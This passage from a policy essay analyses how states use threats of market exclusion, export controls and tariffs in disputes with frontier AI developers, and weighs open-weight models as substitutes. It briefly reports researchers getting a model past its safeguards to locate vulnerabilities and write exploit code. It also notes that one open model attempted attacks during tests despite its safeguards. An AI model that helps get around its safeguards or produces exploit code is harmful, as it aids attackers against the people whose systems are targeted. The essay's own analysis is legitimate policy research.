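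Substitutes helped governments hold out. Indonesians could still buy older iPhones, or bring a new one home from Singapore for their own use, so the ministry was under little pressure to settle. The Emirates had more to lose in 2010 because bankers and visiting executives in Dubai depended on BlackBerry e-mail. In Canada, the loss fell on the publishers the law was meant to help. Canadian researchers later estimated that news outlets had lost about 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram.

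In two cases, BlackBerry and Grok, states acted at about the same time but did not bargain as a group. BlackBerry's maker, RIM, insisted publicly that it made no special deals with particular countries, but Indian officials suspected that it had. If the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India had made a joint demand and published the answer, each would have known what the others had obtained. Simultaneous pressure over Grok probably did lead to a worldwide change, but Britain was among the countries applying it, and xAI's own host state had also begun to act.

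The fourth premise, that a change made for one country spreads to others, therefore has weak support. Firms kept changes local when they could easily tell users apart by country. The changes that spread were either easy to make, like the extra information OpenAI provided, or made in response to complaints from many places at once, like the limits on Grok.

All three AI products were also consumer chatbots, which many people used without paying. Banning a free chatbot costs its developer little immediate income and annoys many voters. A rule that stopped banks from using a model would likely cost the developer more and annoy fewer voters, so developers might take it more seriously, though no case here tests that.

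### Training and release

No government in these cases changed a developer's decision about whether to train a frontier model or when to release it. The opt-outs in Italy and Korea affected training slightly, because developers can no longer use the conversations of people who object. The opt-outs did not require OpenAI or DeepSeek to retrain or withdraw an existing model.

The nearest precedent is a South Korean case about the payment service Kakao Pay, in which the privacy commission ordered a model deleted on the grounds that data had been unlawfully transferred to China, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. The Chinese payment company Alipay had built the model with that data to score customers, and could do without it. A frontier model contains data from nearly every country, and its developer would lose billions of dollars in sales elsewhere if it deleted the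 model to satisfy one of them. The developer would weigh a Korean deletion order against those lost sales, as it would a demand to delay a worldwide release.

### The disputes that leave no record

Public exclusions are a biased sample of what states ask for, because there is usually nothing to report when a developer complies after a private meeting or a ministry drops a demand after a phone call. India's advisory of March 2024 is an exception, because the government issued and withdrew it publicly. Firms can also stay away without a ban, as the American cloud companies did for years with Korean public contracts.

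Suppose states make 100 demands and ten of them end in a public exclusion. If the firm then concedes in eight of those ten, exclusion seems to work 80 percent of the time. If firms had quietly conceded 60 of the other 90 demands, states would have succeeded 68 times in all. If firms had quietly conceded only ten and states had dropped the other 80, states would have succeeded 18 times. In both cases, newspapers would have reported only the ten exclusions.

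The ten public cases are also unusual, because a dispute normally reaches exclusion only when at least one side has misjudged the other or has had no time to bargain. OpenAI had no warning from the Garante, and DeepSeek had apparently launched in Korea without reading Korean law. Both could end the dispute with minor concessions once they paid attention. A developer with a large legal department would probably have made these concessions before anyone blocked it, and would let a dispute reach exclusion only over something it was determined to refuse. As developers gain experience, public exclusions may therefore become rarer and longer, even if the states' leverage stays the same.

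Regulators could provide better evidence from the private stage by publishing their requests and developers' answers after a year or two, with trade secrets removed. The Bank of England, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Japan's Digital Agency presumably all have such correspondence on file, including requests that developers turned down.

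## Withheld models, export controls and trade pressure

In the disputes over ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, states blocked products that developers wanted to offer. Developers also keep products out of markets by choice. Google excluded the European Union when it opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023, and launched it there two months later. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, does not give companies based in the EU the right to use it. A developer that can stay out of a market as large as the EU can also stay out of a smaller one such as Singapore.

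The fifth premise is that neither the developer nor its host state can defeat a smaller state's threat. In 2026, the more serious challenge to this premise came from the host state.

### Who got Mythos Preview

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and to everyone else later, often with stronger safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. About fifty organisations received it through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. They could use it only for defence, and Anthropic paid for much of the early use with credits. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the partners Anthropic named at launch.

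Leicht notes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the first list included no firm or government outside the United States. According to ORF Middle East, a branch of an Indian think tank, the White House cited national security and a shortage of computing power when it blocked Anthropic's plan to expand the programme to 120 organisations.

Germany's Bundesbank publicly called for European access to Mythos, while the Swiss financial regulator worried more that uncontrolled access would endanger the whole financial system. In Singapore, a minister told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to the model and that Singaporeans should not assume they would always get new models early. ORF Middle East found no public announcement that any company outside the United States had joined Glasswing.

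Britain's AI Security Institute did get access, but for testing the model, which is different from letting British banks use it to search their own systems. The institute had skilled testers to offer, and Anthropic used their help again before its next release. At the end of June Anthropic mentioned unnamed "international partners" in Glasswing, so it had presumably admitted some foreign organisations by then.

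### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

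On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

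Anthropic obeyed the order but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. It later reported that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

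On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for government tests.

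Within eighteen days, the United States obtained a change to the worldwide product and a say in future releases. No state is known to have obtained either from a frontier developer based elsewhere by threatening to restrict access to its market. Anthropic would have risked prosecution by defying an export control order in the country that provides almost two-thirds of its revenue, so its expected loss from refusing was far greater than any loss a foreign state could impose by closing its market.

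Foreign users were lucky that Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, because American customers therefore lost the models too and had reason to press for their return. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. Once developers and customers can do that reliably, Washington could cut off foreigners alone, and fewer Americans would object if the ban lasted.

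### What other governments did

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026). A European Commission spokesman said the order showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and Britain's AI minister called access to AI capabilities essential, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*.

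At their summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, and most of the talks were with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. President Emmanuel Macron of France also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planned to press for European access, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended the summit, but the reports describe the plan as one for G7 countries.

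There is little sign that these efforts affected the outcome. Anthropic mentioned no foreign government in its account of how the dispute ended, and the first organisations to regain access were all American. Lutnick credited work to ensure "alignment across the US Government". But he had heard the allies' complaints in person, and the controls ended within two weeks of the summit, so the complaints may have shortened the ban, though only the officials involved could know.

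None of these governments could have used exclusion as a threat, because they were asking for the model.

### From customer to applicant

When a model is on general sale, the developer loses money if a state stops its banks from buying it. In a restricted release, the developer or its host state limits the number of places. Suppose 200 organisations apply for fifty places, and each would bring the developer $5 million in profit. If a bank in Singapore withdraws because the developer refuses an audit, another applicant takes its place and brings in the same profit. The profit at stake, *V*, is then close to zero, so Singapore has almost no leverage even if it is certain to exclude the developer.

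The bank now has to persuade the developer to give it access, and the developer can set conditions. Anthropic, for example, required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and acknowledged that this put it at a real disadvantage with customers. A bank whose regulator wanted faster deletion would have to get an exception from either the regulator or Anthropic, or do without the model.

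States can also end up applying for access to frontier models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists public data, energy and preferential treatment among the incentives a country could offer an American or Chinese company in exchange for access. A memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance considers a bargain in which the United States would assure a buyer country of access in return for that country's safety and security commitments. According to the memo, this would probably work best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data, but probably few governments trust American assurances.

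But most of what banks and ministries buy was not restricted. Fable 5, with its safeguards, went on general sale about two months after the first partners received Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the June dispute and would run a customer-service chatbot well enough. When access is scarce, states therefore lose leverage over the newest models, especially those used for cyber defence, but keep much of their leverage over ordinary commercial ones.

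That could change if restricted releases become longer or more common. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

### Tariffs against digital rules

The United States can also put pressure on the state that makes the demand. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. On 27 June he broke off trade talks with Canada because of its digital services tax, three days before the first payments were due. Canada dropped the tax two days later. India had ended its levy on online advertising in April, while it was negotiating with Washington.

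The threats then broadened. In August 2025 Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on American chip exports for every country with digital taxes, laws or regulations that he considered discriminatory. In December, after the EU fined Musk's company X, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service firms and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral.

Asian governments made some concessions in writing:

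- **Indonesia** agreed in July 2025 to exempt American companies from local content requirements. Five months earlier, such a requirement had helped it get an investment of more than $300 million from Apple.
- **Malaysia** signed an agreement in October 2025 that rules out digital services taxes on American companies. It would also stop Malaysia from making them hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business.
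- **South Korea** promised in November 2025 that its rules on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies.

A tariff can easily cost a state more than its AI market is worth to a developer. The United States imported about $87 billion of goods from India in 2024. Raising the tariff on those goods by one percentage point would add about $870 million a year in duties, near the top of the estimated range for the profit Anthropic has at stake in India. American importers would pay part of it, but Indian exporters would still lose sales.

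Even an unspoken threat of tariffs can matter, because it lowers the developer's estimate of *q*, the chance that the state will carry out an exclusion. In the invented market with $300 million at stake, a 20 percent chance gave an expected loss of $60 million, enough for the state to obtain documents or a local version. If the threat halves that estimate, the expected loss falls to $30 million. The developer still provides documents, at a total cost of $15 million, but refuses the local version, which costs $50 million.

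Trump has somewhat less freedom to impose tariffs suddenly than he had in 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of his tariffs does not authorise tariffs. Other statutes do, but they set time limits or require an investigation first.

### Which trade commitments reach a test

Trade agreements restrict testing requirements less than the threats might suggest. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, limits demands for source code, but it protects only mass-market software owned by people or companies of other member states. The United States is not a member, so an American developer could rely on the agreement only if, for instance, a subsidiary in a member state owned the software. The American free trade agreement with Singapore, in force since 2004, has no clause limiting demands for source code.

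Japan has less room to demand source code, because its 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States protects source code and the algorithms expressed in it. A regulator may still demand them for a specific investigation, subject to safeguards against disclosure. Neither country's bank regulator needs source code to test how a model behaves, because testers can send the model questions through an ordinary account. Whether the agreement protects a model's weights is less clear. No programmer writes them, so they are not source code in the usual sense, but a developer's lawyers could argue that they express an algorithm.

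| Requirement | Source code clause | Promise not to discriminate | Tariff threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks must test every model they use | Does not apply | Does not apply | Unlikely |
| Developers must supply test results | Does not apply, though Malaysia's wider clause might | Applies only if the rule singles out American firms | Possible |
| Developers must open their code to inspectors | Applies, with exceptions | Applies only if the rule singles out American firms | Likely |
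| Only American models need a test | Does not apply | Applies | Likely |

If only American models exceed a rule's size threshold, the US government may call the rule discriminatory even if it never mentions nationality. Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions avoid this problem because they cover every kind of AI, including Chinese and open-source models.

### Leicht's case for bargaining

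Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks states without frontier developers should stop trying to regulate how foreign developers train models. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he anticipates the reply that such states only set conditions for entering their markets. He argues that those conditions regulate development in practice if the market is vital and a developer cannot build a separate product for it.

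He thinks such rules achieve little. Once a rule becomes a serious burden, the developer can ask the US government for help, and Europe has to fear retaliation. The transparency Europe has gained may add little to what California's law on frontier models already requires. He also thinks a law that uses a consumer market to influence foreign companies works best the first time, before its targets learn to resist.

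Second, he claims that the attempt does harm. It lets American opponents describe AI safety as a foreign project, and it requires governments to use their limited influence for a worldwide benefit when their own citizens need protection. Safety advocates then lose the trust of ministers they could help to defend against AI misuse or prepare workers for disruption.

Leicht's *Cut Off*, published a month before the June directive, argues that security concerns, scarce computing and government control will all restrict access to frontier models, and that being an "interested buyer" will count for little. He suggests that states without frontier developers offer American companies cheap energy and good terms for data centres in return for guaranteed access. The host country could cut off the power if a company broke its promise, and American firms with money in those data centres would object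 if Washington forced the company to break it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that a country could offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, when a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months.

The June directive supports much of his diagnosis but exposes a weakness in his remedy. It covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so a user in Abu Dhabi would have lost Fable 5 even if the model had run on a local server. Cutting the power would have punished a company for obeying its government, so the guarantee would have depended entirely on lobbying in Washington. The controls ended after eighteen days, but Anthropic's concessions to the US government explain that at least as well as pressure from business does.

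Leicht does not expect access agreements to remove the risk. His *Import Imperatives* recommends buying from several suppliers, using software that can switch between models, and keeping a less capable model available among close allies in case access is cut off completely. The essay dismisses middle powers' attempts to build their own frontier models. A week after the directive, Leicht told Tom Reed that a group of allied democracies should build a frontier model together, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years.

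### Rules that attract less retaliation

Leicht's objection is strongest against rules that force a developer to change its worldwide product or delay a release, and much weaker against duties on the firms that use a model. A developer can meet most requests for documents, notice of updates or contract terms in one country alone, so his premise that developers cannot build a separate product does not apply. These duties also fall on local banks, whose complaints Washington has little reason to take up.

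His own explanation for why some foreign rules survive is that specialists negotiate them at a technical level, without much public attention. This fits supervisory guidance well, such as a central bank's paragraphs on supplier documentation. American threats have so far concentrated on digital taxes, platform rules and fines, and officials do not appear to have named Singapore's or India's guidance on AI in banking in any public tariff threat. That may be because this guidance has not yet cost an American developer anything.

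Brookings draws a different lesson from the June directive, which is that a country needs a real choice of suppliers if Washington can withdraw access at any time. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey reach a similar conclusion in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). They recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access with domestic computing for running models, open-weight models as a reserve, shared regional capacity and better basic cybersecurity.

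When a state diversifies its suppliers, it has less business to withhold from a particular developer. If the invented market moves half its business to other suppliers, the developer's profit at stake falls from $300 million to $150 million. The threat to exclude the developer becomes more believable because banks already have alternatives, but the state gains leverage only if the chance of exclusion rises from 20 percent to more than 40 percent. The state could instead make exclusion more likely by testing substitutes and rehearsing the switch, while keeping most of its business, and so more profit, at stake.

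### Open-weight models as a substitute

The cheapest substitute is usually an open-weight model, most likely a Chinese one. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 models in April 2026 and priced access at about one-seventh of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.7, according to ORF Middle East. Chinese models accounted for over 45 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, up from under 2 percent in October 2024. OpenRouter's users choose among models more freely than most companies do, so the figure is weak evidence of which models banks use.

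Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The two organizations used different tests, and CAISI is part of the US government, which wants other countries to buy American models.

The newest detailed comparison concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

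| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks completed, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser engine flaws, out of 41, that it exploited fully enough to run its own code | 0 | 20 on average |

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had averaged 16 steps in what appears to be the same simulation. On that measure, Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind. The browser test suggests a wider gap on the hardest work.

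The gap therefore matters little to a bank answering customers' questions but a great deal to a team defending a power grid. Open models make a threat of exclusion believable mainly for routine uses, which are also what most bank regulators supervise.

Replacing a closed model with Kimi K3 can bring new risks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Excluding a closed model from banks would probably not create many new attackers, since criminals can download Kimi K3 whatever Singapore decides. The greater danger is to the banks. Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, which could be expensive if it has access to payments. A bank would need to add its own limits and filters, and a regulator that excludes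 one model for poor safeguards should test the replacement to the same standard.

An open model also leaves a bank unable to answer some of its regulator's original questions. Developers who publish weights generally don't disclose their training data and methods, so the bank still cannot rule out hidden biases or backdoors. It does gain control over updates, because once it has tested a downloaded version, nobody can change that version without its knowledge.

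The United States and China could each make this substitute less dependable. ORF Middle East expects American agencies to scrutinise countries that build widely on Chinese models, much as they did with countries that bought Huawei's telecommunications equipment. China has also intervened beyond its borders. In April 2026 its planning agency ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore.

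Chinese developers may not keep publishing their best models either. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that in August Z.ai released a smaller model under a permissive licence but restricted its flagship. If others do the same, users abroad will keep the versions they have already downloaded, but those versions will fall further behind the frontier.
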